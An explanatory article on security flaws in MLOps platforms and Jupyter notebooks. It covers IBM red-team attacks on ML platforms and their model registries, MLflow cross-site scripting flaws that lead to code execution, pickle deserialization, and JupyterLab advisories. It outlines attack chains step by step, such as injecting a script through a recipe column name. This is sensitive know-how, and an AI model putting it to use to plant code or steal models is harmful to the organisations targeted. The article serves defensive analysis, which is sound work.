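# Security weaknesses in machine-learning operations platforms and notebooks

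## What are MLOps platforms and notebooks, and what does an attacker gain from one?

Machine-learning operations (MLOps) platforms are programs for managing the training, tracking, storage and serving of machine-learning models. Notebooks are documents of text, code and saved output that a person edits in a browser and a server executes. Data scientists do much of their work in notebooks. Both tools are designed to run code that users supply, so an intruder can often run programs on the underlying machine without exploiting another vulnerability. The intruder may also be able to steal training data, finished models, and the passwords and keys that connect one system to the next, since both tools usually hold these or can reach them.

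### From notebook to served model

Suppose a bank wants a model that flags fraudulent card payments. A data scientist opens a notebook in Jupyter, a popular open-source notebook program, loads a table of past payments and tries out algorithms on it. This step, called training, produces the model, a file made up largely of learned numbers called weights. JFrog's *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), a research write-up from a company that sells storage and scanning for software packages, describes what usually happens to the file next.

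Once the experiment works, the team moves the code into a training pipeline, a script that repeats the steps automatically. Kubeflow is a common tool for this. JFrog compares retraining a model when its data changes to the nightly build that rebuilds ordinary software when its source code changes. The pipeline then evaluates the new model and puts it into production if the scores are good enough. Pipelines are mostly Python code, so anyone with permission to create one can run any code they like on the platform.

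The bank keeps each trained version in a model registry, a store from which people and services load models. MLflow, the usual example, also tracks experiments by recording the settings, scores and output files of every training run so that the team can compare them. An engineer picks a version from the registry and promotes it to production, and other machines then routinely fetch it. Anyone who can change a model in the registry can therefore reach every machine that loads it.

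The last step is model serving, which means running the model behind a network interface so that other programs can query it. The bank's payment software, for example, sends in the details of a purchase and gets back a fraud score. Seldon Core packages the model in a container (a bundle of a program and everything it needs to run) and runs it on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. KServe does the same job. A team can also skip serving and build the model directly into an application.

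Few teams use every piece. *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?* (Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues, 2026) examined 969 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that use at least one of eight MLOps frameworks. Of these, 447 used Weights & Biases, another experiment tracker, and 400 used MLflow. Far fewer used the three frameworks for organising whole pipelines: 79 used Prefect, 18 Metaflow and 15 Kedro. This is probably because MLflow takes only a few extra lines of code, while a pipeline framework makes developers restructure their existing code. These projects are all public, and companies may use a quite different mix internally. Companies can also rent the whole chain as one product from a cloud provider, such as Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, Google's Vertex AI or Amazon's SageMaker.

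### The three parts of a notebook system

A notebook consists of a page in the browser, a server, and a kernel, which is the process that executes the code. Jupyter's *Architecture* describes the server as a communication hub, because the page and the kernel cannot communicate directly. When the data scientist presses "run" on a block of code (a cell), the page sends the code to the server, which passes it to the kernel. The kernel executes the code and sends the result back along the same path. The server also loads and saves the notebook file, while the kernel receives only the pieces of code it has to run.

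The server also creates kernels. According to Jupyter's *Architecture Diagrams*, the page sends the server the notebook's name and path and the kind of kernel it needs. The server then launches a matching process and records the session. That process usually runs on the same machine as the server, but an organisation can run kernels on other hosts, for example in a computing cluster.

The kernel can do anything its user account can, such as read files, open network connections and install software. The browser page runs JavaScript, which the browser normally isolates from the rest of the computer. The server between them does not execute cells itself, but it starts kernels and command-line terminals for anyone with the right credentials. As a result, according to Jupyter's security guide, "access to the Jupyter Server means access to running arbitrary code".

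By default, the Jupyter server generates a random token at start-up, which a browser must present to gain access. Unless an administrator adds restrictions, every logged-in user can read files, change them and run code. A user can also turn off the login by setting both the token and the password to empty strings, which the guide advises against unless another layer controls access.

Unlike most documents, a saved notebook includes the output of earlier runs, and the browser displays that output in a page that can run JavaScript and send code to the kernel.

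### Terms for the flaws

Browsers use a page's origin, the combination of scheme, host and port in its address, to decide what the page's scripts may access. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* gives the example of two pages from one host, one fetched over http and the other over https. Their schemes and ports differ, so the browser stops a script in one page from reading the other. For the same reason, a script on an unrelated website cannot normally read a notebook open in another tab.

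Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a flaw that gets around that barrier by letting an attacker's script run within a page the victim trusts. For example, if a shop's website displays customer reviews exactly as people typed them, an attacker can post a review containing a script, which then runs in the browser of everyone who reads it. According to *Cross-site scripting (XSS)* on MDN, a widely used reference site for web developers, such a script can do anything the site's own code can do, including sending requests in the victim's name. In a shop, such a request might place an order.

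Remote code execution (RCE) is an attacker's ability to run code of their choice on someone else's machine. For example, a photo site has an RCE flaw if an outsider can upload a program disguised as a picture and get the site's server to run it. Notebooks are designed to let users run code remotely, so doing so counts as an attack only when the owner hasn't given the person running the code access.

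Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a flaw that lets an attacker make a server send requests of the attacker's choosing, often to internal addresses the attacker can't reach directly. For example, many websites will fetch a file from any address a user enters, so an attacker can enter the address of an internal machine. *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* (2026), a textbook chapter, uses the 2019 breach of the bank Capital One as an example. The attacker made a service in Amazon's cloud request security credentials from an address that only internal machines could use, then used those credentials to extend the attack. The breach exposed the personal and financial information of more than 100 million people. Internal services are especially vulnerable to SSRF because their operators often don't require a password, assuming that no outsider can connect.

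Deserialization means rebuilding program objects from a file. Some file formats hold only data, but others can contain instructions that run during the rebuilding. Many machine-learning tools save models in one of the latter, Python's built-in pickle format, so a data scientist who opens a stranger's pickled model may run the stranger's code. Python's documentation warns that a malicious pickle file can execute arbitrary code as it loads, and suggests JSON, a plain text format, for data from untrusted sources.

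A CVE is an identifier in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, to which authorised organisations add entries. Each vulnerability in the list has one record, under the rule in the CVE Program's *About CVE*. For example, CVE-2024-27132 is a single XSS flaw that JFrog found in MLflow. CVSS is the standard formula for scoring a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Under the current versions of the formula, the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as high and scores of 9.0 or above as critical. Version 2 had no critical band, so a score of 9.1 would have counted as high.

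### Flaws by design and flaws by mistake

The dangers above include both implementation flaws and inherent flaws, a distinction JFrog drew in its 2024 survey of six open-source MLOps platforms. An implementation flaw is a coding or configuration error, which ought to get a patch and a CVE. An inherent flaw comes from a format or process working as designed, and it usually gets neither.

JFrog gives the example of an imaginary Python library with a function called "unjson_and_unpickle", which takes JSON text, extracts one field and loads its contents with pickle. Anyone who controls the text can therefore run code on the machine. JFrog says the library should not get a CVE, and presents this as the general consensus. It reasons that Python's documentation already covers the danger of pickle, that the function's name makes clear what it does, and that in most cases nobody could make the function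 safe without defeating its purpose, so the developer who calls it is responsible.

That reasoning works for experienced Python programmers, who have had years to learn about pickle. JFrog worries that machine-learning users do not yet know which everyday actions carry the same risk, because the field is newer. A company that relies on new CVEs and patches to stay safe will not learn about inherent flaws that way.

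The distinction is useful but not always clear. JFrog counts missing logins as implementation flaws, which it says should get CVEs, but it reports that most of the missing logins it describes never got one. Whether a platform with no password is broken or was meant for a private network depends on what its maintainers say they intended, so the absence of a CVE is weak evidence that a tool is safe.

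### What IBM's testers took

The most detailed public account of what an intruder can get comes from X-Force Red, an IBM team that carries out simulated attacks for clients. *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, a whitepaper by Hawkins and Thompson that IBM released in January 2025, describes attacks on the commercial platforms Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Vertex AI. *Becoming the trainer*, which Hawkins published later that year, covers attacks on MLflow and SageMaker and returns to Azure. Nearly all of the attacks begin with a stolen credential.

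| Platform | How the attacker gets in | What the attacker does there |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Machine Learning | Tricks a data scientist into granting an access token | Downloads models; in the later study, also replaces one with a version that runs the attacker's code |
| BigML | Finds an access key in a public code repository | Downloads private training datasets |
| Vertex AI | Breaks into the company network by phishing and copies access tokens from an engineer's workstation | Exports models to cloud storage, then downloads them |
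| MLflow | Reads a login that a data scientist left in a notebook | Downloads models from the registry |
| SageMaker | Finds Amazon keys in a public code repository, or uses a stolen token to alter the company's training code | Downloads and replaces models; opens a command line on the training machines |

The MLflow case shows how access to one tool can give an attacker access to another. The attacker uses a data scientist's Azure login to open a notebook. The notebook sends its results to an MLflow server, and the data scientist has typed the MLflow username and password into the code. The attacker uses these to log in to MLflow, then lists the models in the registry and downloads one.

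One of the SageMaker attacks reaches further, into the company's other systems. The attacker finds a token for the company's source-code system on a shared drive and uses it to add a command to a file in a machine-learning project. When the training environment pulls in the updated code and runs it, which happens automatically at many companies, the command gives the attacker control of the training machine. Hawkins reports that the environment variables on such machines (settings that programs read when they start) often include credentials for other systems, such as MLflow servers and data lakes, the large stores where companies pool their raw data.

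Some of these attacks need few permissions. Stealing a model from SageMaker requires only read access to SageMaker and to Amazon's file storage. Planting code in a model requires write access to the storage but only read access to SageMaker. The attacker downloads the model, replaces its pickle file with a malicious one and uploads it again, and the code runs when someone deploys the model. Locking down SageMaker without also securing the storage would not prevent this.

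Hawkins and Thompson describe their three attacks as example scenarios, which are best read as demonstrations. The later study offers stronger evidence, because Hawkins states that the team has carried out its scenarios in engagements for clients. The techniques have therefore worked against real companies, with their permission, but Hawkins does not report how many clients were involved or how often an attempt failed. IBM also sells this kind of testing. Its remark that criminals are probably building private toolkits for MLOps platforms is a guess based on motive, and it cites no observed toolkit. The motives it lists are plausible: avoiding the cost of training a model, obtaining personal or medical data, extortion and sabotage.

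In IBM's attacks, the platforms gave the attacker the same access as the login's rightful owner, so there is no bug for Microsoft or Google to patch. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), an academic survey, summarises the first study as showing that the platforms are "vulnerable to attacks by adversaries with valid credentials", which is true of most systems. An example of an actual bug is CVE-2023-23382, which Nitesh Surana of the security firm Trend Micro found in Azure Machine Learning. The service was writing credentials into its logs as readable text. IBM's work shows what an attacker can do with a login, but not much about how hard the platforms are to enter without one. A flaw that lets an attacker run code in a data scientist's notebook would expose the same passwords and models without a stolen login.

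## How does cross-site scripting become code execution in a notebook?

On most websites, the damage from an XSS flaw is limited to what the site's own pages can do. For example, a malicious script in an online shop's customer reviews can't open files on the victim's computer or install programs on the shop's server, because no page on the site has a function for either.

The main purpose of a Jupyter page is to send code to a kernel, so a script that gets into the page can send code as well. In its security guide, Jupyter divides requests to the server into reading, writing and executing, and advises administrators to treat permission to execute as equivalent to all the others, since code in a kernel can read and change files by itself. The script runs in a page where the victim has already logged in, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's password or token.

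### From cell output to a new cell

A cell can output HTML and JavaScript as well as plain text, and the browser renders the HTML and runs the JavaScript. Users want this because developers usually build interactive charts that way. Jupyter displays the output inside the notebook page, under the page's own origin, so the browser's same-origin rule doesn't separate the output from the rest of the page. A script in one cell's output can read and change the rest of the notebook and operate its controls.

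JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024), a follow-up to its survey of MLOps platforms, demonstrates this with a script that adds a code cell to the open notebook, fills it with Python and runs it. The script imitates mouse clicks on the notebook's toolbar, and the server receives what looks like an ordinary request from the logged-in user. The Python writes one word to a temporary file as harmless proof that it ran.

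JFrog calls the technique a "Jupyter sandbox escape", although by its own account there is no sandbox around the output. It classes the technique as an inherent flaw because Jupyter is working as designed. The technique isn't much use to an attacker on its own, since anyone who can persuade a victim to run a malicious cell could write the malicious part in Python. *Security Considerations*, from the documentation of Thebe, a tool that makes code samples on web pages runnable, calls this kind of case "self-XSS", in which the victim runs code that is malicious or that they don't understand.

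The technique matters more when the script appears in the output of code the victim has good reason to trust, such as a well-known library. This requires a bug in the library, and JFrog found two such bugs in MLflow.

### CVE-2024-27132: a script in a recipe

Both bugs were in MLflow Recipes, a feature that ran a standard machine-learning task as a fixed series of steps, such as loading the data, training a model and evaluating it. The main settings were in recipe.yaml, a file written in YAML, which is a plain text format for names and values. One line, for example, named the column that the model should learn to predict. A program that reads such a file should get only text and numbers from it, not executable code.

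Uriya Yavnieli of JFrog found a way to get a script from that file into a notebook page. JFrog demonstrated the attack on one of MLflow's own sample recipes, which trains a model to tell red wine from white:

1. The attacker edits recipe.yaml. The original names "is_red" as the column to predict, and JFrog replaced that name with a short script inside HTML tags.
2. The victim runs the recipe in JupyterLab, the current version of the Jupyter interface. MLflow loads the wine data and looks for a column with the name in the file. There isn't one, so MLflow stops with an error message that includes the name.
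3. MLflow builds an HTML report on the failure, called a failure card, from a template with a gap for the error text. It should escape the text first, which means replacing characters such as angle brackets with codes that a browser displays as ordinary characters. The vulnerable versions inserted the text as it was.
4. JupyterLab displays the card as the cell's output. The browser treats the column name as part of the page's HTML and runs the script.
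5. The script adds a cell to the notebook, writes Python in it and runs it. The page sends the Python to the server, which passes it to the kernel.
6. The kernel executes the Python on its host machine, with all the permissions of the account it runs under.

MLflow's error lets the script run in the browser. After that, the attack uses only features that Jupyter offers to every user.

The attack works only if the recipe fails. This probably helps the attacker, because a data scientist who sees an error about a missing column is likely to suspect a typo, and by then the script has already run. But the new cell might reveal the attack, since it appears in the open notebook in JFrog's demonstration.

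The victim doesn't have to do anything unusual either. The sample victim code in JFrog's advisory for this flaw, *JFSA-2024-000631930* (2024), is almost the same as the example in MLflow's documentation, which creates the recipe, runs it, inspects the training results and loads the finished model.

The flaw affects MLflow up to version 2.9.2. *CVE-2024-27132* (2024), an entry in GitLab's public database of flaws, lists version 2.10.0 as the fix. It gives the flaw a severity score of 7.5, while *PYSEC-2024-240* (2024), an entry in OSV's database, gives it 9.6.

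### CVE-2024-27133: a script in a table

The other flaw Yavnieli reported leads to the same result without a malicious recipe. According to JFrog's *JFSA-2024-000631932* (2024), MLflow also failed to sanitize the fields of dataset tables before displaying them. Even if a data scientist wrote the whole recipe, running it on a table from another source could therefore run a script from that table in the notebook. As before, the script could then add a new cell and run Python in the kernel.

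The advisory doesn't specify which part of the display contained the fields. They were most likely in the step card, the report that MLflow showed after each step of a recipe, because step cards included profiles of the dataset. If so, the script could run without the recipe failing, and the victim might not see an error.

JFrog's advisory is about datasets from untrusted sources. The same flaw might also have affected a trusted dataset that contained text written by outsiders. The bank in the earlier example collects its own payment records, but shops choose the names that appear in them. A script in a shop's name might have reached the notebook, depending on which fields MLflow displayed.

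Users who read MLflow's release notes for version 2.10.0 to decide whether to upgrade could easily have missed the fix, because the notes gave no sign that security was involved. GitLab's *CVE-2024-27133* (2024) links the fix to a code change that the notes describe only as fixing an issue with the "card display format". The notes don't list the change that fixed the recipe flaw, though they refer readers to a fuller log.

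MLflow removed the entire Recipes feature in version 3.0 to concentrate on its core functions, so neither flaw exists in current releases.

### Why Jupyter trusted the output

Jupyter's developers knew that output could contain scripts, so they built a defence meant to stop code from running just because a user has opened a notebook that someone else wrote. The defence dates from version 2.0 of IPython, the project that Jupyter grew out of.

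When a user runs a notebook and saves it, Jupyter computes a signature from the notebook's contents and a secret key, then stores it in a database that only this user can write to. When the user opens a notebook, the server computes its signature and looks for a match in the database. If it finds one, the browser may run the scripts in the saved output. If it doesn't, Jupyter sanitises the output by removing scripts and anything else that could run. If an attacker emails the user a notebook with a script in its saved output, Jupyter removes the script because the user's database has no matching signature.

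People used to hide JavaScript and styling in text cells, but Jupyter now sanitises these cells even in a trusted notebook.

Jupyter applies no such check to output from a live session and trusts whatever comes out of a cell the user ran. The guide sums up the policy as "Did the current user do this?" For the MLflow flaws the answer is yes, because the victim ran MLflow and MLflow produced the card. The attacker wrote only a column name or a field in a table, and Jupyter cannot identify which parts of an output came from data that a stranger supplied.

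The defence is therefore weaker than it looks, because it tracks who ran the code but not where the data came from. It is enough only if every library escapes the data it displays. This makes each library author responsible for the security of the notebook page, and some of them may not know it. A missing escape in a report template looks like a minor display bug, and MLflow's release notes described one that way.

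The policy also affects saved notebooks. If a victim runs the malicious recipe and then saves the notebook, the failure card counts as the victim's own output under Jupyter's rules, so the new signature covers it. When the victim reopens the notebook, the script should run again, even without MLflow. A colleague who opens the same file has a different key and gets the sanitised version. But Jupyter suggests that collaborators can share a signature database so they don't have to approve each other's notebooks. In a team that does this, the script should run for the colleague too.

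Users can also override the check by marking a notebook as trusted from a menu or the command line. Jupyter offers this option for notebooks that would take too long to re-run or can't be re-run. Re-running every cell has the same effect, because new output replaces the untrusted output. Both are normal things to do with a colleague's notebook, and either one removes the protection.

The newer notebook program marimo has the same policy as Jupyter. It sanitises everything it displays until the user first runs a notebook, then trusts the outputs on the grounds that the user's own code generated them. A library that inserts a stranger's text into its HTML output could cause the same problem in marimo, although JFrog demonstrated its attack only in JupyterLab.

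### Whose machine runs the code

JFrog's advisories call the result "client-side" RCE because the victim is using MLflow as a client library and the attacker doesn't break into an MLflow server. The term can be misleading, since the script runs in the victim's browser but the Python runs wherever the kernel is, usually on the same machine as the Jupyter server.

Many data scientists run Jupyter on their own laptops, so the browser, the server and the kernel are all on one computer. The attacker then gets the victim's access to that computer, including project files, private documents, saved passwords and any company network the laptop is connected to.

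On a shared server, the attacker's code runs on the server, not on the victim's laptop. Which files it can access depends on how the administrator set up the accounts. If each person has a separate account, the code can access the victim's files and whatever the group shares. If several people's kernels run under one account, it can access all of their files. Restricting Jupyter's file browser wouldn't help much while users can still run code.

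With a hosted notebook service, the code runs on the provider's machine. The attacker gets the customer's data there and any cloud credentials the notebook can use, but would need another flaw to reach other customers. MLflow supported Recipes on Databricks, a commercial hosted service, but JFrog's demonstration doesn't show that the attack worked there. The attack would fail on any service that displays cell output under a separate origin.

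In all of these cases, the machine probably holds credentials for other systems. According to MLflow's documentation, a recipe's profile (a file of settings for a particular user or environment) can contain the model registry's address and the credentials for storing models in it. JFrog also shows MLflow credentials stored as environment variables on a data scientist's machine. An attacker who gets this far is in much the same position as IBM's testers after they found an MLflow login in a notebook.

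### What the attacker still needs from the victim

The attack works only if the victim has a vulnerable version of MLflow, obtains the malicious recipe or dataset, and runs it in a notebook that displays HTML. The US cybersecurity agency CISA judged that attackers could not automate the attack, according to the record for CVE-2024-27133 in GCVE (2024), a public vulnerability database.

JFrog suggests that a victim might download a malicious recipe from an untrusted source, or that an attacker on the same network might alter a trustworthy recipe as the victim downloads it. The second seems unlikely for anyone who followed MLflow's instructions, which have users copy recipe templates from GitHub over an encrypted connection.

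CVE-2024-27132 adds little to the risk of running a stranger's MLflow recipe, because a recipe can run malicious code without XSS. In its August 2024 survey, JFrog described a recipe as "just a YAML file", which would make the attack surprising. But MLflow's documentation and JFrog's December write-up both describe a whole directory, with Python files for steps such as loading the data and training the model. Running a recipe runs those files, so an attacker who supplies the whole directory can put malicious Python in one of them and doesn't need a failure card, a script or a notebook.

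An earlier flaw had also let attackers run code through the YAML file. The file could contain placeholders, which MLflow filled in with a template engine, a program that inserts values into a template and can evaluate small expressions. Snyk's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements Used in a Template Engine* (2023) describes CVE-2023-6709, which let an attacker run code through this engine. The attack didn't involve a browser, and the victim only had to load the configuration, not run the recipe. MLflow fixed this flaw in version 2.9.2, but that version still had both of Yavnieli's flaws.

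CVE-2024-27132 gave attackers something new only in a narrower set of cases. For example, the victim might write the Python files and copy only the YAML settings from someone else, or might check a stranger's Python carefully but skip the YAML because it is supposed to be harmless. Someone who read the YAML carefully would have a fair chance of noticing a script where a column name should be.

The objection is much weaker for CVE-2024-27133, the dataset flaw. Data scientists constantly work with tables that other people made, and a table, unlike a recipe, isn't supposed to run code. No one can read every field of a table with a million rows. A user who avoided strangers' code and models would still have been exposed. The dataset flaw is therefore better evidence that XSS in a notebook deserves attention, even though JFrog published a much fuller account of the recipe flaw.

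### Does every XSS flaw in a machine-learning library count?

JFrog concludes from this research that people should treat "all XSS vulnerabilities in ML libraries as potential arbitrary code execution", because a victim might be running the library in Jupyter. The mechanism behind this claim is solid, since JFrog published the faulty MLflow code and Jupyter's documentation confirms that fresh output is trusted and that access to a kernel allows code execution.

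The GitLab and OSV entries repeat sentences from JFrog's advisory, so they add little independent support for the claim that the recipe flaw leads to RCE in a notebook. For the dataset flaw, the CVE record lists JFrog as the CNA, the organisation that assigned the identifier. JFrog also found that flaw and published the advisory whose wording the databases repeat.

The word "all" is harder to defend, because JFrog's examples are two flaws in one feature of one library. JFrog doesn't say how many XSS flaws in other libraries can reach a notebook page. Some clearly can't, because the attack works only if the script runs in a page that controls a kernel.

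MLflow's web interface is the most important exception. People use it to browse experiments and models in a browser tab separate from any notebook. Red Hat's *Bug 2455899 (CVE-2026-33865)* (2026) records an XSS flaw in how MLflow reads MLmodel files, which describe saved models, and rates it medium. It is a stored flaw, meaning that MLflow saves the script and delivers it to people who view the page later. Such a script would normally run in MLflow's own web pages, where it could do whatever the victim can do in MLflow but would have no notebook toolbar to click and no kernel to send code to.

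Cross-site scripting might still lead to code execution by a longer route. If the victim has permission to change models in the registry, the script could replace one with a malicious file, whose code would run when another machine loaded it. JFrog's word "potential" could cover this route, but the attacker would rely on the registry and an unsafe model format, and the attack would not involve Jupyter.

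Embedding MLflow's interface in a notebook doesn't necessarily let a script in the interface control the notebook. MLflow's documentation shows how to embed the interface with an iframe, a window in one web page that displays another. In the example, the notebook and the MLflow server have different addresses and therefore different origins, so the browser stops a script in the iframe from controlling the notebook. The origins also differ on a single laptop if Jupyter uses port 8888 and MLflow uses port 5000, as in their documentation, because the port is part of the origin. The browser doesn't block such a script if the iframe's contents have the same origin as the notebook.

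Current versions of MLflow still put a lot of material into notebooks. Since version 2.20, MLflow has been able to display traces, which are step-by-step records of what an AI application did, directly in Jupyter. The display is on by default and uses an iframe whose contents come from the tracking server. Traces often include text from outsiders, such as users' questions to a chatbot, so if MLflow failed to escape that text, an attacker could easily inject a script. But the script would normally run with the tracking server's origin, which would separate it from the notebook page. The failure card lacked this separation because MLflow put its HTML straight into the cell's output.

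The attack also fails where there is no notebook page. Users could run recipes from the command line, where a terminal displays an error message as text and doesn't run scripts in it. An automated job that nobody watches in a browser is also safe. If someone later opened the failure card by itself in an ordinary browser tab, the script would run, but the page would not be connected to a kernel.

Other libraries produce reports that could be exploited in the same way as MLflow's cards. Metaflow, a pipeline framework, also has cards, which are HTML reports that developers can fill with text from their own code. The MLflow flaws began with text placed in reports like these, but Metaflow doesn't necessarily have a similar bug.

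JFrog's rule is therefore a sensible first assumption about a new advisory, but it is too broad as a description of the flaws themselves. Whether an XSS flaw amounts to RCE depends mainly on whether the library puts the affected HTML directly into a live cell's output. If it does, the flaw is as urgent as any other RCE flaw that needs a victim's help, even if the advisory lists it only as XSS. Jupyter's own code can also put untrusted text into the notebook page, and an attacker can exploit a mistake there regardless of which libraries the victim uses.

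## What flaws have been found in the notebook software itself?

MLflow's flaws put a script into output that Jupyter trusted because the victim had just run the code. Jupyter is supposed to stop everything else it displays, such as a stranger's saved output, Markdown text or an image, from controlling the page. In 2026, Jupyter's developers published advisories for at least five flaws in JupyterLab that let such content control the page. All five could let an attacker act with the victim's access, regardless of which libraries the victim had installed.

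| Flaw | What the attacker prepares | What the victim does | Fixed in JupyterLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42557 | A notebook or Markdown file containing a button | Opens the file and clicks the button | 4.5.7 |
| CVE-2026-40171 | A notebook containing a disguised control | Opens the notebook and clicks the control | 4.5.7 |
| CVE-2026-67338 | A package in Python's public package index | Clicks the package's name in the Extension Manager | 4.5.9 |
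| CVE-2026-73415 | An SVG image | Opens the image in JupyterLab, then in a new tab | 4.5.10 and 4.6.2 |
| CVE-2026-73417 | A settings file | Imports the file, or does nothing if the attacker can write to a shared settings folder | 4.5.10 and 4.6.2 |

A user who upgraded to version 4.5.7 to get rid of the malicious buttons still had the flaws in the Extension Manager, the image viewer and the settings file.

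### HTML that does harm without a script

Jupyter's developers had already learned in 2024 that removing scripts from untrusted content isn't enough, from a flaw (CVE-2024-43805) that attackers could exploit through DOM clobbering. Browsers let a page's scripts read some named HTML elements as if they were variables. If a script looks up a setting by name, an attacker can add an element with that name, and the script reads the attacker's value instead. This takes only plain HTML, so a filter designed to remove scripts won't block it.

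*HTML injection in Jupyter Notebook and JupyterLab leading to DOM Clobbering* (2026), a Jupyter advisory reprinted by OSV, describes a flaw that attackers could exploit when a user opened a notebook with a malicious Markdown cell or previewed a malicious Markdown file. The attacker could then read any data the user could read and send any request in the user's name. On a Jupyter server, such requests can start a kernel and run code in it.

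The fix changed the sanitiser, the part of JupyterLab that cleans untrusted HTML. According to the advisory, some Markdown may no longer display properly, so JupyterLab has a setting, allowNamedProperties, that restores the old behaviour. The name suggests that the new sanitiser strips the element names attackers need. If so, the fix blocks the technique wherever JupyterLab uses the sanitiser, not only in the reported case. But the scripts that can pick up the wrong value may still be there, so an administrator who restores the old behaviour to fix a broken document probably reintroduces the vulnerability.

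JupyterLab had had similar flaws before. Vulners' *JupyterLab vulnerable to SXSS in Markdown Preview* records another XSS flaw that an attacker could exploit with a malicious Markdown file. OSV's *JupyterLab vulnerable to potential authentication and CSRF tokens leak* (2026) describes a separate flaw that could expose a user's login token to a third party when the user clicked a malicious link, but only with an older version of the Jupyter server.

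### Buttons that ran commands

JupyterLab has a named command for each action a user can take, such as running a cell or deleting a file. A feature called the command linker lets an author attach one of these commands to a button in a document. A tutorial could, for example, include a button that opens the next file.

CVE-2026-42557 came from the way two parts of JupyterLab worked together. The sanitiser left command attributes on buttons in untrusted content. Another part listened for clicks anywhere on the page and ran the clicked button's command without checking where the button had come from. An attacker could therefore save a notebook with a button in its output and send it by email or post it on GitHub. The button could look exactly like a legitimate control, according to Jupyter's advisory, reprinted in OSV's *JupyterLab's command linker attributes in HTML enable one-click command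 execution* (2026).

Jupyter's signature check correctly identified the output as someone else's, and the sanitiser removed any scripts from it. Neither protection stopped the button's command, because JupyterLab's own code ran it, not a script in the output.

One click could execute code in the available kernels, delete files, or open so many kernels and terminals at once that a shared server became unusable for others. According to the advisory, the victim would immediately see code running and could stop it, but deleted files might go unnoticed for some time. Being able to stop the code is little protection, though, since it can copy a password in a fraction of a second.

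An attacker who got the victim to click several buttons in the right order could also take over a terminal, which might have access to more than the kernels did. This attack required clipboard permission and worked only in Chromium-based browsers, such as Chrome. Extensions made the problem worse, because the attacker could also use any command an extension added to JupyterLab.

CVE-2026-40171 combined the same weakness with Jupyter's help command. Jupyter's announcement of the fixes, *Security releases*, describes command links "chained with help command" to steal the victim's login token. Daniel Teixeira of NVIDIA's AI Red Team reported the flaw. OSV's advisory, *Jupyter Notebook Vulnerable to Authentication Token Theft via CommandLinker XSS* (2026), classes it partly as an open redirect, a flaw that sends users to an address the attacker chooses. The help command probably opened such an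 address and passed the token along, but the advisory doesn't give the steps.

An attacker with the token could log in as the victim from another computer, even after the victim had closed the notebook, so the victim wouldn't see a new cell or a running command. The attacker would need to reach the server over the network, and Jupyter on a laptop normally accepts connections only from that laptop, so a stolen token is more dangerous on a shared or cloud server.

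Users who couldn't upgrade could prevent the token theft by disabling JupyterLab's help extension. The advisory for the broader button flaw lists no workaround for ordinary users.

### Links, images and settings files

JupyterLab's Extension Manager is a panel for finding and installing extensions. By default it lists packages from PyPI, a public index where anyone can upload Python packages. Each extension's name links to a home page that the package's author supplies.

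Before version 4.5.9, JupyterLab didn't check that the link on an extension's name was a web address. Browsers also accept links that begin with "javascript:" and run the rest as a script. According to the copy of Jupyter's advisory in Corgea's *JupyterLab*, an attacker could exploit this flaw (CVE-2026-67338) by publishing a package with such a link, and the script would run under JupyterLab's origin when someone clicked the extension's name.

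The victim didn't have to install the package. Many people would click the name to learn about an extension before installing it. But the package had to appear in the victim's list or search results, so the attacker would need a name or description that people were likely to search for.

CVE-2026-73415 let SVG images run scripts under JupyterLab's origin. An SVG file contains drawing instructions as text and can also contain scripts. Browsers ignore these scripts when a page displays the file as a picture, but run them when someone opens the file as its own page. JupyterLab's image viewer displayed the picture safely, but the scripts could run if the user then opened it in a new tab. According to NVD (2026), this happened because the viewer created a temporary "blob" address for the image and withdrew it too early.

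*JupyterLab Image Viewer Stored XSS via Malicious SVG File* (Kandhare, 2026), from the security firm SecureLayer7, instead describes a "data" address, which contains the whole image as text, and lists only versions 4.6.0 and 4.6.1 as affected. NVD's version is more convincing. Browsers give a blob address the origin of the page that created it, but they give a page from a data address a separate origin, so scripts in that page couldn't control JupyterLab. Kandhare also mentions a fix for the 4.5 series, which would be unnecessary if only 4.6 had the flaw.

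CVE-2026-73417 is a flaw in how JupyterLab handles two settings that control the left and right margins when a notebook displays its code and output side by side. JupyterLab put their values into the page's styling without checking them, according to the CVE record in OSV's *JupyterLab* (2026). An attacker could therefore enter a script instead of a width, much as JFrog did with the column name in MLflow's recipe.

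An attacker could get the malicious settings into JupyterLab in two ways. According to the copy of Jupyter's advisory in Docker Scout's *GHSA-pppj-hq3g-57pj*, a victim could import a file called overrides.json with a button in the Settings Editor, expecting it to change only preferences. Alternatively, an attacker who could write to a folder from which JupyterLab loads settings could put the file there, and JupyterLab would apply it at start-up without any action by the victim. The second method mainly threatens groups that share a file system without strict permissions.

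The advisory mentions JupyterLab 4.5 and later, but the CVE record lists versions from 3.3.0. Both may be right, because the advisory describes the import button as a feature of the later versions, while the unchecked margin settings are probably older. A planted file could therefore have worked in versions without the button. Administrators can also use overrides.json to turn off command links, which gives people a good security reason to share such files.

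The severity scores for these flaws are an unreliable guide to their relative danger. Docker Scout lists the settings flaw at 8.6, while Lutra Security's *JupyterLab before 4.5.9 Stored XSS via Extension Manager* (2026) lists the Extension Manager flaw at only 5.1. Both flaws let a script run under JupyterLab's origin after the victim does something that looks harmless. The lower score is based on the assumption that the flaw does no damage to JupyterLab itself and only slight damage to other systems. That assumption would be reasonable for many websites but is hard to defend for a page that controls a kernel.

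### Did the fixes remove the cause?

In each of these cases, the attacker supplied something that people expect to be inert, such as a picture or a margin width, and JupyterLab turned it into something that could act. The same mistake appeared in jupyterlab-git, an extension for the version-control program Git. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Jupyterlab/Git package* (2026) describes how the extension inserted file names into the page as HTML when it displayed renamed files. An attacker could put a script in a file name, and Amazon's security team found that this could lead to RCE.

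Correcting the command linker should stop untrusted buttons from running any command, including those from extensions, which explains how one release could fix both the general flaw and the token theft. However, JupyterLab kept the feature, and the advisory doesn't explain how the new version determines which buttons can run commands.

JupyterLab's Extension Manager now accepts only http and https links, according to *CVE-2026-67338*, a write-up by the security vendor SentinelOne. Blocking only "javascript:" links would have let through other schemes that can also cause trouble. The fix covers every dangerous kind of link, but only in that panel. The developers needed a second change to reject relative links, which have no scheme or host.

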